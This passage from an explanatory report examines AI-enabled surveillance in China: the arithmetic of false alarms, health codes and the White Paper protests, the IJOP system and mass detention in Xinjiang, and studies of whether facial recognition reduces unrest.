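The table below repeats the calculation for the same million people. The rows with the same software are calculated on the assumption that the scores of innocent people and of threats follow bell curves of equal width. Real scores may not, so these rows are only an illustration.

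| Software and threshold | Threats caught, out of 10 | Innocent people flagged | Innocent people flagged for each threat caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original software and threshold | 9.9 | 10,000 | 1,010 |
| Same software, flags 1 innocent person in 10,000 | 8.2 | 100 | 12 |
| Same software, flags 1 innocent person in 100,000 | 6.5 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Better software, flags 1 innocent person in 100,000 | 9.9 | 10 | 1 |

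With the first stricter threshold, the police flag 99% fewer innocent people and miss fewer than two additional threats. A ruler would then act on the list if stopping a threat mattered more than about 12 times as much as avoiding harm to an innocent person, down from 1,000 times. Better software could remove most of the false alarms without missing any more threats. Some innocent people will always resemble threats, so the dilemma never quite disappears, but it can become small enough for a ruler to tolerate.

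The police can also raise the base rate by searching a smaller group. If they run the original software only on 1,000 people who have signed a petition, ten of whom are organisers, it will flag 9.9 organisers and 9.9 other people, so half of the people flagged are organisers. Anastasopoulos and Lian, who object to predictions about a whole population, accept that AI can strengthen a regime when it helps the police sort through leads or recognise people they already suspect.

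The arithmetic is not the best reason to doubt such predictions. Ten known threats are very few examples for software to learn from. To check that the software flags only one innocent person in 100,000, the police would have to know whether each of several hundred thousand people was a threat. And someone who will join a protest next month, after losing a home or a job, may have done nothing yet that distinguishes them from their neighbours, in which case more computing power would not help to identify them.

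### Citizens who hide and officials who mislead

People also change their behaviour once they know what the police are looking for. They use code words, wear masks, leave their phones at home or move from public posts to private chats. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target. Software trained on their old behaviour will miss the new behaviour, so its owners have to keep retraining it.

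Language models weaken this argument somewhat, since they can recognise a new euphemism that nobody has put on a list, but they cannot read a conversation that took place on a walk without phones. People in an opposition movement who avoid public posts and speak only to trusted friends are harder to catch, but they will also find it harder to recruit strangers, so a ruler may gain from surveillance even when it catches nobody.

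The other problem is that officials inside the government may distort the information. Local officials depend on their superiors for promotion, so they have reason to report what those superiors want. If the leadership demands stability, they may suppress alerts, and if it demands vigilance, they may exaggerate threats. Surveillance software then turns these distorted reports into precise-looking scores, which leaders may trust more than they would trust the officials. The companies that sell the software may also overstate its accuracy.

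In *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in Foreign Affairs, the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace made a similar argument about self-deception. They argued that an autocrat's AI learns from data that censorship and fear have already distorted, so it may confirm the ruler's mistaken beliefs instead of correcting them, leaving the ruler more confident and worse informed.

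This seems more likely for some kinds of data than for others. A county's report on public satisfaction passes through officials who want it to look good. Records of ticket purchases and camera footage can reach the capital without going through those officials, and Rinaldi and Mei's account of AI as a workaround suggests that the leadership wants AI partly for this reason. So a ruler might use AI to find out where people are and still be mistaken about what they think.

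Xu also recognises that repression may teach people to hide their views even better, leaving the government with less information in the long run. He expects governments to respond by keeping most repression secret and publicising only a few cases as a warning.

### The belief that someone is watching

Surveillance can also work through fear, as Feldstein expected. Jeremy Bentham's panopticon was an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could look at any prisoner at any time. The prisoners would behave because they never knew when he was looking. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that autocrats gain in the same way when people overestimate AI's power, which they call the "panopticon bluff".

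False alarms matter less for deterrence. In the example with a million people, the list is nearly useless for finding opponents because almost everyone on it is innocent. But a real opponent has a 99% chance of being on it, while a person who stays out of politics has a 1% chance, so anyone who knows these odds has a strong reason to stay out. The incentive weakens if the police flag so many obedient people that obedience no longer seems to offer protection.

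Some evidence suggests that people change their behavior in response to surveillance. In a talk listed in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu concluded from experiments, a national survey and a study of the 2015 explosion in Tianjin that digital surveillance suppresses political participation. He also thought it could expand quickly without much public resistance, because people find it unintrusive. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that being watched makes people in China follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to surveillance and learn the actual risk of disobeying.

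A ruler who relies on fear may also misjudge the public. Frightened people will pretend to be loyal, so the government can't tell how many would turn against it if the fear went away. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect the bluff to stop working when people see the technology fail. That seems plausible if a mask can fool the system, but less so if the system makes mistakes and still catches most protesters.

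### Health codes and blank sheets of paper

During the Covid-19 pandemic, an app gave hundreds of millions of people in China a green, yellow or red health code, which could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter public places or leave home. Anastasopoulos and Lian use this system as their main example of the calibration dilemma. The authorities were trying to miss as few infections as possible, so the system produced many false positives. Some people had to quarantine after receiving a red code, with no clear explanation and no practical way to appeal.

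In 2022, after a corruption scandal at several rural banks in Henan province, customers wanted to travel there to demand their money. Local officials reportedly turned the customers' health codes red to stop them. Protests over the frozen accounts still took place that July and ended in violence.

In the Henan case, which Anastasopoulos and Lian present as a failure of the system, officials already knew whom they wanted to stop, so they didn't need software to predict anything. This makes the case different from the false positives in Anastasopoulos and Lian's arithmetic. The pandemic had given officials an easy way to act, because everyone already carried a travel permit that an official could cancel remotely. The case therefore supports the early warnings that repression would become easier, even though it involved little or no AI. It also damaged the system's reputation, since people could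 see that a red code might have nothing to do with their health.

Public anger grew during 2022. In October, banners attacking the "dictator" and the surveillance state appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge. In November, people in several cities protested against the lockdowns, and some also made political demands. Many held up blank sheets of white paper, which expressed dissent without any words for a censor to find, and the demonstrations became known as the White Paper protests. On 7 December, the government announced its broadest relaxation of Covid rules since the pandemic began.

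Extensive surveillance did not prevent the protests, which were large and happened in many places at once. Carrozza and colleagues add that the protests grew out of months of earlier ones against lockdowns, so there had been plenty of warning. A system designed to find unusual individuals works poorly when most of the country shares a grievance. In Xu's terms, the number of people willing to protest had grown far beyond the few radicals whom targeted arrests could remove.

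Anastasopoulos and Lian go further and describe the change of policy as "threshold whiplash", in which a regime tightens control until people push back and then abruptly loosens it. This is less convincing because people were angry about the lockdowns themselves, and many would have been angry even if every red code had been correct. The economy was also under strain, and officials said the virus had weakened. It is therefore hard to know how much the health codes' errors contributed to the protests or the change of policy.

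While the government lifted the Covid rules, it also detained or pressured some of the protesters and suppressed public discussion of what had happened. Finding people after a protest is much easier than predicting who will join one, because the police know the place and time, and most of the people in the footage took part.

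## What happened in Xinjiang, and who decided it?

In Xinjiang, in the far north-west of China, the police tried to identify people who might cause trouble in the future and detained them. Most of China's nearly 11 million Uyghurs, a largely Muslim people with their own Turkic language, live there alongside Kazakhs, Han Chinese and others. From 2017, the authorities sent perhaps a million people or more to "re-education" camps without trial. Leaked police files and speeches show how surveillance led to detention and which officials ordered the campaign.

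The police relied on a data system called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combined records on everyone in the region and flagged people for investigation. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor, supplied it. The police almost certainly used the IJOP to choose whom to detain, but it is much less clear that they needed it.

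### What the IJOP collected and flagged

The best evidence of how the system worked comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The organisation obtained a November 2017 version of the phone app that connected officers to the IJOP, and the Berlin security company Cure53 reverse-engineered it. The app seems to have been genuine, since its digital certificate matched that of another product from the same developer and a person who knew the app recognised the screenshots. Because Human Rights Watch had no password and never connected to the police servers, it could see what the app required officers to do but not how the central system chose its targets.

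Much of the data came from machines, including street cameras (some with facial recognition), devices that detect nearby phones and computers, and checkpoints on roads and at the gates of housing compounds. Some checkpoints also recorded the identifying numbers of people's phones without their knowledge as they walked through. Petrol stations made drivers swipe their identity cards. The IJOP seems to have drawn on electricity and parcel delivery records too.

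Officials typed much of the rest into the app, which had fields for a person's height, blood type, political affiliation, religious status, car colour, bank account and relatives.

The app's code listed 36 "person types" that officials should watch for. Some were religious, such as unofficial imams and people who had made the pilgrimage to Mecca without permission. Others were people who seldom used their front door, had given up their smartphone, had more children than the law allowed or had moved house. The last type was "other". Officers also had to check phones for 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, Skype and many programs that get around censorship. A person could also come under suspicion because of a relative, for example if the relative had a new phone number.

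Human Rights Watch found that much of the system seemed to follow simple "if a, then b" rules. For instance, if the person buying petrol was not the car's registered owner, an officer had to find out why. A clerk could apply the same rule by comparing two lists, though far more slowly.

### From a flag to a camp

An officer received each flag in a phone app as an "investigative mission". If a household had used an unusual amount of electricity, the app showed the dates and the meter reading. The officer questioned the resident and chose a reason from a menu that included new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation". The officer then reported whether the police should investigate further.

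At checkpoints, officers could receive instructions through the app to collect information from a person, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately. It is unclear from the code whether a human or an automatic rule chose between these instructions.

Officials reviewed the behaviour of most people flagged, along with other information, before deciding whether to detain them. Police officers and other administrators made these decisions. China's constitution requires a prosecutor or court to approve every arrest, but Human Rights Watch found no sign that either took part.

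Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes the results in one part of Aksu prefecture. It draws on a leaked spreadsheet that lists more than 2,000 detainees, why each was detained, and the batch in which the IJOP flagged them. An anonymous source in Xinjiang sent the file to Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government.

Human Rights Watch checked whether the file was authentic. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 people on it as close relatives. Fourteen of 27 Chinese mobile numbers led to accounts on the messaging service WeChat, most of which seemed to belong to Uyghurs from Aksu. The same source had supplied recordings from inside a detention facility. A search for court verdicts on 20 people with recorded crimes found none, but the public database of verdicts has many gaps. These checks make a forgery unlikely, but they cannot confirm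 every entry.

One woman on the list, whom Human Rights Watch calls Ms. T, had "links to sensitive countries". The evidence was four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, which the file recorded to the second. When researchers rang the number, Ms. T's sister answered. Another detainee had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, and officials considered some people suspicious partly because they were born after 1980. Officials gave terrorism or extremism as the reason for about 10% of the detentions, but accused none of these people of committing or planning violence. About four in five of them were on the list because of a relative.

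A second leaked file covers 311 people from Karakax County, all related to someone who had gone abroad and not returned. *The Karakax List*, a 2020 study by Adrian Zenz, examines how officials judged each detainee's family before deciding on release. The most common reason for detention was breaking birth control rules. Local officials would normally know about extra children without AI.

An official who had worked with the IJOP told Human Rights Watch that the police at first arrested people they suspected of supporting militants or joining riots. Then each area received a quota for arrests, the official said, and the pressure to meet it led officers to pick people at random, including drunkards and people who argued with neighbours, and accuse them of extremism.

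The same official said that officers could not keep up with the missions. When the system lost track of a villager, officers would ask whether he had been working in the fields and, if he agreed, record that everything was fine. The app scored officials on their work and logged their location whenever they filed a report, so their superiors could check that an officer had visited the house, but not whether the officer had asked honest questions. This is one person's testimony, but it fits the vague reasons on the Aksu list, such as "generally acting suspiciously".

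### One week in June 2017

In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published secret documents known as the China Cables. They included a manual for running the camps and four bulletins about the IJOP. Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, had approved the manual.

The documents came through a chain of exiled Uyghurs, according to ICIJ's *Read the China Cables Documents*. Specialists in Chinese government papers judged them authentic, and two people who had previously seen Zhu's signature recognised it. The Chinese government called the documents "pure fabrication".

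One bulletin, dated 25 June 2017, counts the people whom the IJOP had flagged in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang over about a week. The Irish Times' *China Cables* gives the fullest breakdown:

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sent to "education and training" camps | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Criminal detention | 706 | 2.9% |
| Preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 8.6% |
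| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 1.7% |
| Total | 24,412 | 100% |

Two-thirds of the people flagged were soon in a camp or a cell. The share rises to 89% if we exclude those the police could not detain and those with no recorded outcome. The officials who reviewed the cases therefore spared very few people that week.

Some of the remaining names were errors or posed practical problems. Officers could not find some people, and others had died but someone else was still using their identity cards. Students and government employees could be "difficult to handle".

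Officials had chosen to treat a flag from the software as almost sufficient grounds for detention, so these figures do not show that the software decided who went to the camps. Another bulletin, on Xinjiang residents who had gone abroad, told officials to detain those for whom "suspected terrorism cannot be ruled out". Proving that someone will never become a terrorist is almost impossible. More accurate software would have spared few people from detention under this standard, because the police did not need evidence that a suspicion was correct.

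A fourth bulletin, on the app Zapya, shows how wide the search was. The IJOP had found the app, which shares files without an internet connection, on the phones of about 1.87 million Uyghurs. Officials linked 32 of these users, or about one in 58,000, to membership of terrorist organisations. Even if all 32 links were correct, using Zapya was almost worthless as a sign of terrorism, for the reasons given in Anastasopoulos and Lian's arithmetic of rare threats.

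### The orders from Beijing and Urumqi

The crackdown followed several years of violence. In 2009, riots in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese. From 2013, Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. Xi Jinping toured Xinjiang in April 2014 and told officials to show "absolutely no mercy". The next month, after a bombing at an Urumqi market, the government launched its "Strike Hard Campaign against Violent Terrorism".

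The Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation's *Innovating Repression* summarises later research by Zenz, who works for the foundation. He found that senior officials ordered local ones to "innovate" in removing religious extremism, and that the resulting local experiments led to the re-education camps. From 2014, the authorities also sent 200,000 officials and employees of state organisations to visit and monitor people at home.

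Work on the data system was under way before Chen Quanguo, the regional leader most closely associated with the camps, arrived in Xinjiang. CETC announced in March 2016 that it had won a contract for software to predict terrorism from people's everyday behaviour. Chen became Xinjiang's party secretary that August. He had run Tibet and brought its system of small street-corner police stations to Xinjiang. Mass detention began in his first year.

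Much of the evidence about who gave the orders comes from the Xinjiang Police Files, tens of thousands of documents that an anonymous hacker took from police computers in two counties. In *The Xinjiang Police Files*, Zenz (2022) describes how he compared identity numbers and the technical data in photographs, matched buildings to satellite images, and confirmed the dates of speeches from public reports to check the documents. A group of 13 news organisations also did its own checks.

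Zenz concedes that someone could plant false documents to discredit researchers, but argues that only the Chinese government could have produced so much consistent material. His employer campaigns against communism, and he also helped authenticate the China Cables, so the news organisations' separate work matters.

The speeches and documents give the following sequence:

- **Late 2016:** Chen gave party officials a speech that presented the coming crackdown as Xi's plan for southern Xinjiang.
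- **2017:** Xinjiang began a five-year plan to "stabilize" the region in the first year and reach "comprehensive stability" by the fifth. After a senior party leader visited in April and reported crowded prisons, Xi ordered more staff, more space and more money for detention.
- **May 2017:** Chen criticised the police in one prefecture for being too soft when they detained people for re-education. He wanted officers to treat people returning from abroad like serious criminals, with handcuffs and blindfolds, and to shoot anyone who tried to escape.
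- **November 2017:** Zhu's manual told camp staff to double-lock dormitory doors, prevent escapes and hold people for at least a year.
- **June 2018:** Zhao Kezhi, China's minister of public security, praised the re-education work in Urumqi and promised central funding for more detention centres. Three days later, Chen told officials that Xi had personally sent him to make Xinjiang stable.

The evidence for Xi's order on detention space is a quotation in Zhao's speech, not the order itself. Chinese officials routinely praise Xi, so the speech's general tributes to him prove little. But the instruction is specific, and Zenz reports in ChinaFile that construction of detention facilities increased sharply in the second half of 2018, as Zhao had promised.

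Regional leaders still had some freedom. The Jamestown Foundation's *Evidence of the Chinese Central Government’s Knowledge of and Involvement in Xinjiang’s Re-Education Internment Campaign* accepts that provincial leaders can act with considerable autonomy as long as they follow Beijing's wishes, but finds that the central government was specifically involved in this case. According to Zenz's later research, the pressure to "round up all who should be rounded up" led local authorities to detain far more people than the plan required. Most likely, Beijing set the aim and funded the campaign, Chen and Zhu chose the methods, and local officials competed to meet or exceed their targets.

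County officials who disagreed could change little. In November 2019, The New York Times, citing another leak, the Xinjiang Papers, reported that Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county, had quietly released more than 7,000 detainees. The party removed and prosecuted him. Under the replacement test, a more lenient county chief did not change the campaign for long, but a different decision by Xi or Chen probably would have.

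### Why did policy turn to mass detention?

In *Counterterrorism and Preventive Repression* (2020), Sheena Greitens, Myunghee Lee and Emir Yazici offered an explanation for why the party moved in early 2017 from targeting suspected militants to detaining and re-educating a large part of the population. They argued that domestic unrest, a harder line on ethnic minorities and Chen's arrival all played a part but did not fully explain the change or its timing.

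Their additional explanation was a new fear of foreign militants. Between 2014 and 2016, Chinese leaders saw evidence of contact between Uyghurs and armed Islamist groups in South-East Asia and the Middle East, including Syria. Few people were involved, but the leaders concluded that the wider Uyghur population was vulnerable to recruitment and that the state had to act before militants could build networks in Xinjiang. This fear would help explain why phone calls abroad and foreign travel appear so often among the reasons for detention.

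In *The Spectre of Insecurity*, Leibold puts more weight on irrational fears that China might break apart, and on the leaders' belief that accommodating ethnic minorities had failed. Zenz describes a slide into "political paranoia". These accounts differ on how realistic the fear was. The contacts with militants were real, but they cannot justify detaining someone over a call from a sister. The birth control cases on the Karakax list also suggest that the campaign soon went well beyond foreign militants.

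None of these explanations starts with a fall in the cost of surveillance, which would be central to the structural argument. Technology could still have influenced the decision by making leaders think they could screen a whole population. The March 2016 contract suggests that officials believed this kind of prediction could work, but the documents do not show that mass detention depended on that belief.

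### The UN assessment and China's reply

OHCHR (2022), the UN human rights office's assessment of Xinjiang, followed allegations that the office had received since late 2017. It found severe restrictions on a wide range of rights and discrimination against Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups. The office said this treatment "may constitute international crimes, including crimes against humanity", as quoted in *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report* by the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a campaigning organisation in Geneva. The office is not a court, so this finding is not a conviction.

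The UN office did not establish how many people the authorities had detained. The strongest local figures come from spreadsheets in the Police Files, which cover almost everyone in Konasheher county and show that over 12% of its ethnic minority adults were in camps, detention centres or prisons in 2018. Zenz estimates that one to two million people across Xinjiang had been held in such places by the late 2010s. This estimate is less certain than the county figure because it extrapolates from partial records to a whole region, where detention rates may have varied widely.

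Zenz also cites a passage in which Zhao speaks of two groups of two million people who had absorbed separatist or extremist ideas. This is weaker evidence for the total, because Zhao was counting people with supposedly dangerous beliefs and never said how many were in detention.

China's government denied that detention camps existed and described the sites as vocational training centres that taught Mandarin, law and job skills. Its embassy in London said that trainees could go home regularly. But the manual allowed them to leave only for illness or other special circumstances, and required staff to accompany and control them.

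According to Newlines Institute's *The Evolution of China's 'Preventive Counterterrorism' in Xinjiang*, the government's defence is that it detected early signs of radicalisation and educated people before they could attack anyone. The embassy said in 2019 that there had been no terrorist incident in three years.

The government tightly controls information about violence in Xinjiang, so outsiders have trouble checking whether attacks stopped. If they did, that could be evidence that the crackdown as a whole reduced violence, but it would not show how much AI contributed, because during the same years the authorities also confiscated passports, put police stations on street corners and locked up a large share of the adult population.

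### Could the campaign have run without the software?

People did much of the work. Besides the 200,000 home visitors, Xinjiang advertised more than 90,000 police and security jobs in Chen's first year, according to Zenz and Leibold's 2017 study of recruitment notices. Chen boasted in May 2017 that 100,000 police and paramilitary officers were pursuing suspects. Other provinces sent thousands more. In Qira county, 810 auxiliary police officers, 31% of the total, worked at the camps. The IJOP increased the police's workload by giving them more people to visit, question and guard.

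Experts disagree about how advanced the software was. James Mulvenon, one of the specialists who authenticated the China Cables, described the IJOP to ICIJ as a machine-learning system that replaced human judgement. Human Rights Watch thought it might be less sophisticated than the authorities claimed. The Human Rights Watch view has better support because it is based on the app's code, while the bulletins Mulvenon examined give results and instructions. The central system could still have used more complex methods, and a research laboratory that CETC set up in Urumqi in 2017 was working on such methods.

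Many of the reasons for detention required no prediction. Officials could find former prisoners, large families and people with passports in existing records, and neighbours could report who prayed. Officials can also fill a quota without good information. In 1937 and 1938, the Soviet secret police used card files and informers to convict more than 700,000 people under a single order that set regional quotas.

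The earliest detentions on the Aksu list date from mid-2016, before the authorities rolled out the IJOP in late 2016 and early 2017. The first cases may therefore have come from older police methods, although an early version of the system could already have been in use.

The police could not have used paper files to find 1.87 million users of a phone app, or to match petrol purchases to car owners across the region every day. Compiling a list of more than 24,000 names would have taken them far longer than a week. These tasks needed digital records and a fast way to search them, but not necessarily AI. Facial recognition helped them confirm identities and follow people, but the police app could also identify someone by an identity card or phone.

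The software probably made the greatest difference outside the camps. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim moved around freely for a week after leaving a police detention centre. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. The police told him the list changed every day and he should stay at home. Others could travel within their home district but not beyond it.

Under Mao Zedong, the authorities kept most people where they were registered to live. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) let the police restrict selected people while others kept travelling to work, so the government could have tight control without halting the economy. A paper blacklist could not have reached every checkpoint as quickly.

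Mass detention on a similar scale was probably possible without AI, given the quotas, the police hiring and how little suspicion police needed to detain someone. It would have been slower, relied more on informers and caught a somewhat different set of people. This judgement is uncertain because the campaign covered all of Xinjiang, so there is no comparable area where police had the same orders but no IJOP.

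Officials also used the data to check applicants for police jobs and poverty relief, and in one area to choose politically reliable people for a scheme that sent Uyghurs to factories elsewhere in China. A procurement document from January 2020 recorded that CETC had built an IJOP system for about 281 million yuan (43 million US dollars) in Yinchuan, the capital of Ningxia, a region further east with a large population of Hui Muslims. Human Rights Watch could not establish how the police there were using the system.

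### From camps to prisons and quieter surveillance

In his June 2018 speech, Chen said that the police would become less visible but that their numbers would not fall. By 2022, many of the checkpoints and street patrols had gone, but surveillance remained pervasive. The authorities released some detainees and gave others long prison sentences, so the closure of a camp is weak evidence that its inmates are free. One former detainee told Zenz that over 66% of the people in a particular camp went to prison in 2019.

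Repression has continued in a less visible form since Beijing replaced Chen Quanguo, the party secretary who ran the mass detentions, in December 2021. His successor, Ma Xingrui, put more emphasis on economic growth, and Chen Xiaojiang replaced Ma in July 2025. Xi travelled to Urumqi that September for the region's 70th anniversary and again called for stability.

Much less information is available about 2025 and 2026 than about the peak of the campaign, because independent reporters cannot work freely in Xinjiang and many witnesses cannot leave. A former insider in the Chinese police has described detentions of up to 15 days in harsh conditions meant to frighten people into obedience. Demand for new software has also continued. The proposal to flag travel by "high-risk" Uyghurs, which OpenAI disclosed in 2025, and the state's funding of AI models for the Uyghur language both point to more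 automated monitoring, but neither shows how many people the police now detain because of it.

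## Does police use of facial recognition reduce unrest in China?

Xinjiang's campaign had no comparison group, but cities across China bought facial recognition at different times and in different amounts, so researchers can compare them. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared 344 prefectures, each usually a city and the countryside around it. They concluded that police buy more facial recognition after unrest, that the technology reduces later unrest, and that the companies with the contracts then develop more software.

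There is strong evidence that unrest leads to purchases of facial recognition, but weaker evidence that the purchases reduce unrest. The main estimate is that having more of the technology weakens surges of unrest by about a quarter, but the true figure could be anywhere from near zero to a half.

### Counting unrest and contracts

The data on unrest come from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports around the world. It lists 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. Demands include calls for a change of leader, and threats include boycott threats. Judging by the averages in the article, only about a quarter of the events were protests, so many of the events counted as unrest may not have involved a crowd on the street.

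Beraja and colleagues searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for the names of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition. They found 28,023 contracts with police forces and other security agencies. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

This method identifies contracts by the seller, so it probably includes some that have little to do with facial recognition. Hikvision, for example, is on the list of companies but also sells ordinary cameras. The main analysis leaves out contracts signed by the central and provincial governments. Xinjiang's regional government signed almost 40% of the police contracts there, so the results are a poor guide to Xinjiang.

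### Police buy after unrest

Police forces bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), purchases rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The standard error was 0.04, so the true value is probably between 0.12 and 0.28. This means that about 18 more events in one quarter were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next, compared with an average of 1.7.

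This comparison accounts for lasting differences between prefectures and for nationwide changes over time, so the result does not simply reflect big cities having more protests and more contracts. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, jumped in the quarter after it and then fell back. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras, which supply the software with images.

Something else might still cause both the unrest and the purchases of facial recognition. If a large employer closes, for instance, workers may protest while the city spends more on security for reasons unrelated to the protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked for unrest that arose partly by chance. Weather affects whether angry people gather on a given day and how easily the police can respond, but a police chief has no obvious reason to buy facial recognition because of a thunderstorm. They combined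 18 weather measures, such as rain, wind and visibility, with a marker for days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, and used a statistical program to select the combinations that best predicted local unrest. The best predictor was thunder on a day with unrest elsewhere.

Counting only the unrest that these conditions predicted gave a larger effect on purchases, at 0.38 standard deviations. This figure depends partly on how the method randomly divides the data. Over 100 random divisions, the median estimate was 0.24, close to the result of the simple comparison.

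Police departments also recruited fewer officers a year after buying the software, and more of the recruits went into desk jobs, where they could analyse what the software found. The fall was small and could plausibly be due to chance. Departments hired about six fewer recruits a year for each additional standard deviation of purchases, against an average of 59. This modestly supports the early prediction that AI would let a government watch people with fewer officers. In Xinjiang, by contrast, the police hired on a huge scale.

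### Less unrest from the same weather

Police buy facial recognition where there has been unrest, so simply comparing places that have more of it with places that have less cannot show whether it works. Beraja and colleagues compared how much unrest the same kind of weather produced in places with different amounts of police AI. They measured police AI by counting all the facial recognition contracts that local security agencies had signed by the previous quarter.

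Their main result, without the controls for place, time and local income, is:

unrest = 0.92 × weather − 0.008 × police AI − 0.23 × (weather × police AI)

Unrest, weather and police AI are all measured in standard deviations from the average, and "weather" means the amount of unrest predicted from the weather conditions. When the weather is one standard deviation more favourable to unrest than usual, unrest rises by 0.92 in a prefecture with average police AI. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more police AI, it rises by 0.92 − 0.23 = 0.69, a quarter less.

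The table shows this result and three related ones as percentages of the weather effect. The ranges are calculated from the published standard errors and do not include uncertainty about the weather effect.

| One standard deviation more of | Change in the effect of weather on unrest | 95% range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Police AI | −25% | −49% to 0% |
| Police AI combined with cameras | −62% | −111% to −13% |
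| AI bought by other public bodies | −5% | −11% to +2% |
| Unrest in the previous quarter | −1% | −5% to +3% |

Police AI seems to work better with more cameras, although that estimate is very imprecise. Cameras without the software had no clear effect.

AI bought by hospitals, schools, state banks and similar bodies serves as a placebo. If police AI were merely a sign of a modern, competent prefectural government, AI bought by these other bodies should also be associated with less unrest, and it barely is. However, the gap between the police and placebo estimates is 0.18, with a standard error of about 0.12 if one treats them as independent, so chance could explain it.

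In average weather, one standard deviation more police AI was associated with only about 0.15 fewer unrest events per quarter, compared with an average of 2.4, and this difference became indistinguishable from zero after an adjustment for population. Prefectures with both more police AI and more cameras had more unrest in average weather. Police buy the technology where unrest is growing, which could hide a reduction, so these results don't prove that it fails. The study provides evidence about surges of unrest, but no reliable estimate of how many events the technology prevents overall.

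Dizikes (2023), in *How an “AI-tocracy” emerges*, quotes Beraja as saying the result "suggests that the technology is effective in chilling unrest". That is a reasonable interpretation of the main estimate, but a few places may strongly influence it. The standard deviation of unrest is almost eight times the average, so most prefectures had few events and a small number had many. Results for protests alone are similar and about as uncertain, and there is no clear effect on demands.

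### Problems with weather and news reports

Researchers often use weather as a stand-in for something they cannot randomise. This method works only if weather affects the outcome through that thing alone. *Rain, Rain, Go Away* (Mellon, 2025) reviews 289 studies and identifies 194 potential violations of this condition. Mellon also shows that weather's other effects on the outcome are often strong enough to overturn published results.

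A flood might affect purchases without any protest, by damaging police equipment or cutting a city's tax income. Beraja and colleagues controlled for local income and government revenue. They also found that weather alone, not combined with the marker for unrest elsewhere, did not predict purchases, which makes a direct effect less likely. But weather alone did not strongly predict local unrest either. The method therefore relies heavily on the timing of unrest elsewhere, and nationally tense periods may also bring political campaigns or extra security money that reach some cities more than others.

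Neighbouring places also share the same weather. *Spurious Weather Effects* (2015) shows in simulations that standard tests can find an effect that doesn't exist in up to 99% of cases if neighbours also follow similar trends. That is the worst case, and nobody has shown that it applies here. But Beraja and colleagues calculated their standard errors as if each prefecture were independent of its neighbours, so the true ranges may be wider than those in the table.

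The larger difficulty, which Beraja and colleagues acknowledge, is that cities do not buy police AI at random, even if the weather is random. A city that buys a lot of it may also have more informers, stricter censors or a more anxious party secretary. They tested several such explanations and found that allowing for police hiring hardly changed the result, and that weather had much the same effect on unrest whether or not the local leader had good prospects of promotion. But such checks cannot cover everything else a security-minded city may be doing at the same time.

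Censorship could also produce a false result. If cities with more police AI are better at keeping protests out of the news, they will appear calmer than they are. Beraja and colleagues reply that China has generally not censored reports of local unrest, and that their counts of unrest are similar to those from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia.

More recent evidence from social media is less reassuring. Freedom House, a US pro-democracy organisation, collects reports of protests through its China Dissent Monitor. It checked 2,970 posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, about protests from June to December 2025 and found that two-thirds had disappeared. Censors were most likely to delete posts about petitioners, injured people and their families, protests in Beijing or Xinjiang, and police detaining or attacking protesters. Deletion of posts about police action is a particular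 problem for research on repression, because a protest may be more likely to vanish from the record if the police act against it.

This is only indirect evidence against *AI-tocracy*, which used news reports from an earlier period. To explain that paper's results, censorship would also have to hide a larger share of the unrest that follows certain weather in cities with more police AI than in other cities. That is possible if the same cities invest in both censorship and police AI, but it requires a stronger assumption than censorship in general.

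### Newer data on cameras and the people behind them

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a paper for an August 2026 conference, is close to a replication with different data. It covers 136,330 protests, many times the number in the GDELT record. The researchers measured cameras on the street instead of cameras listed in contracts, using image recognition to find them in 8.2 million street-view pictures from 577,637 places.

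Cities that had bought more facial recognition had fewer protests, and the difference was largest where cameras were densest. The number of cameras alone made no reliable difference to how many protests a city had. There were fewer protests within 200 metres of the most heavily watched spots, but some appeared to have moved 200 to 400 metres away. The researchers conclude that cameras mainly change where people protest, while facial recognition helps the police find organisers before a protest grows.

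This supports the view that the software matters more than the cameras. It is still a correlation, and cities that buy facial recognition may differ in other ways. But these cities had fewer protests even though police buy facial recognition after unrest, which should make the cities look more restless.

Other researchers give people more of the credit for reducing unrest. China divides its neighbourhoods into small "grids", and local governments employ grid workers to visit households, settle disputes and report trouble. Guo (2024), in *Under Watchful Eyes*, combined statistics with interviews and fieldwork in Shaanxi province, and found that adding grid workers made complaints less likely to turn into unrest, while adding cameras did not. The workers know the residents, so they can promise one person help and warn another about the consequences of protesting. Guo did find that digital surveillance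 reduces the number of protests, so the disagreement is about the stage at which surveillance helps.

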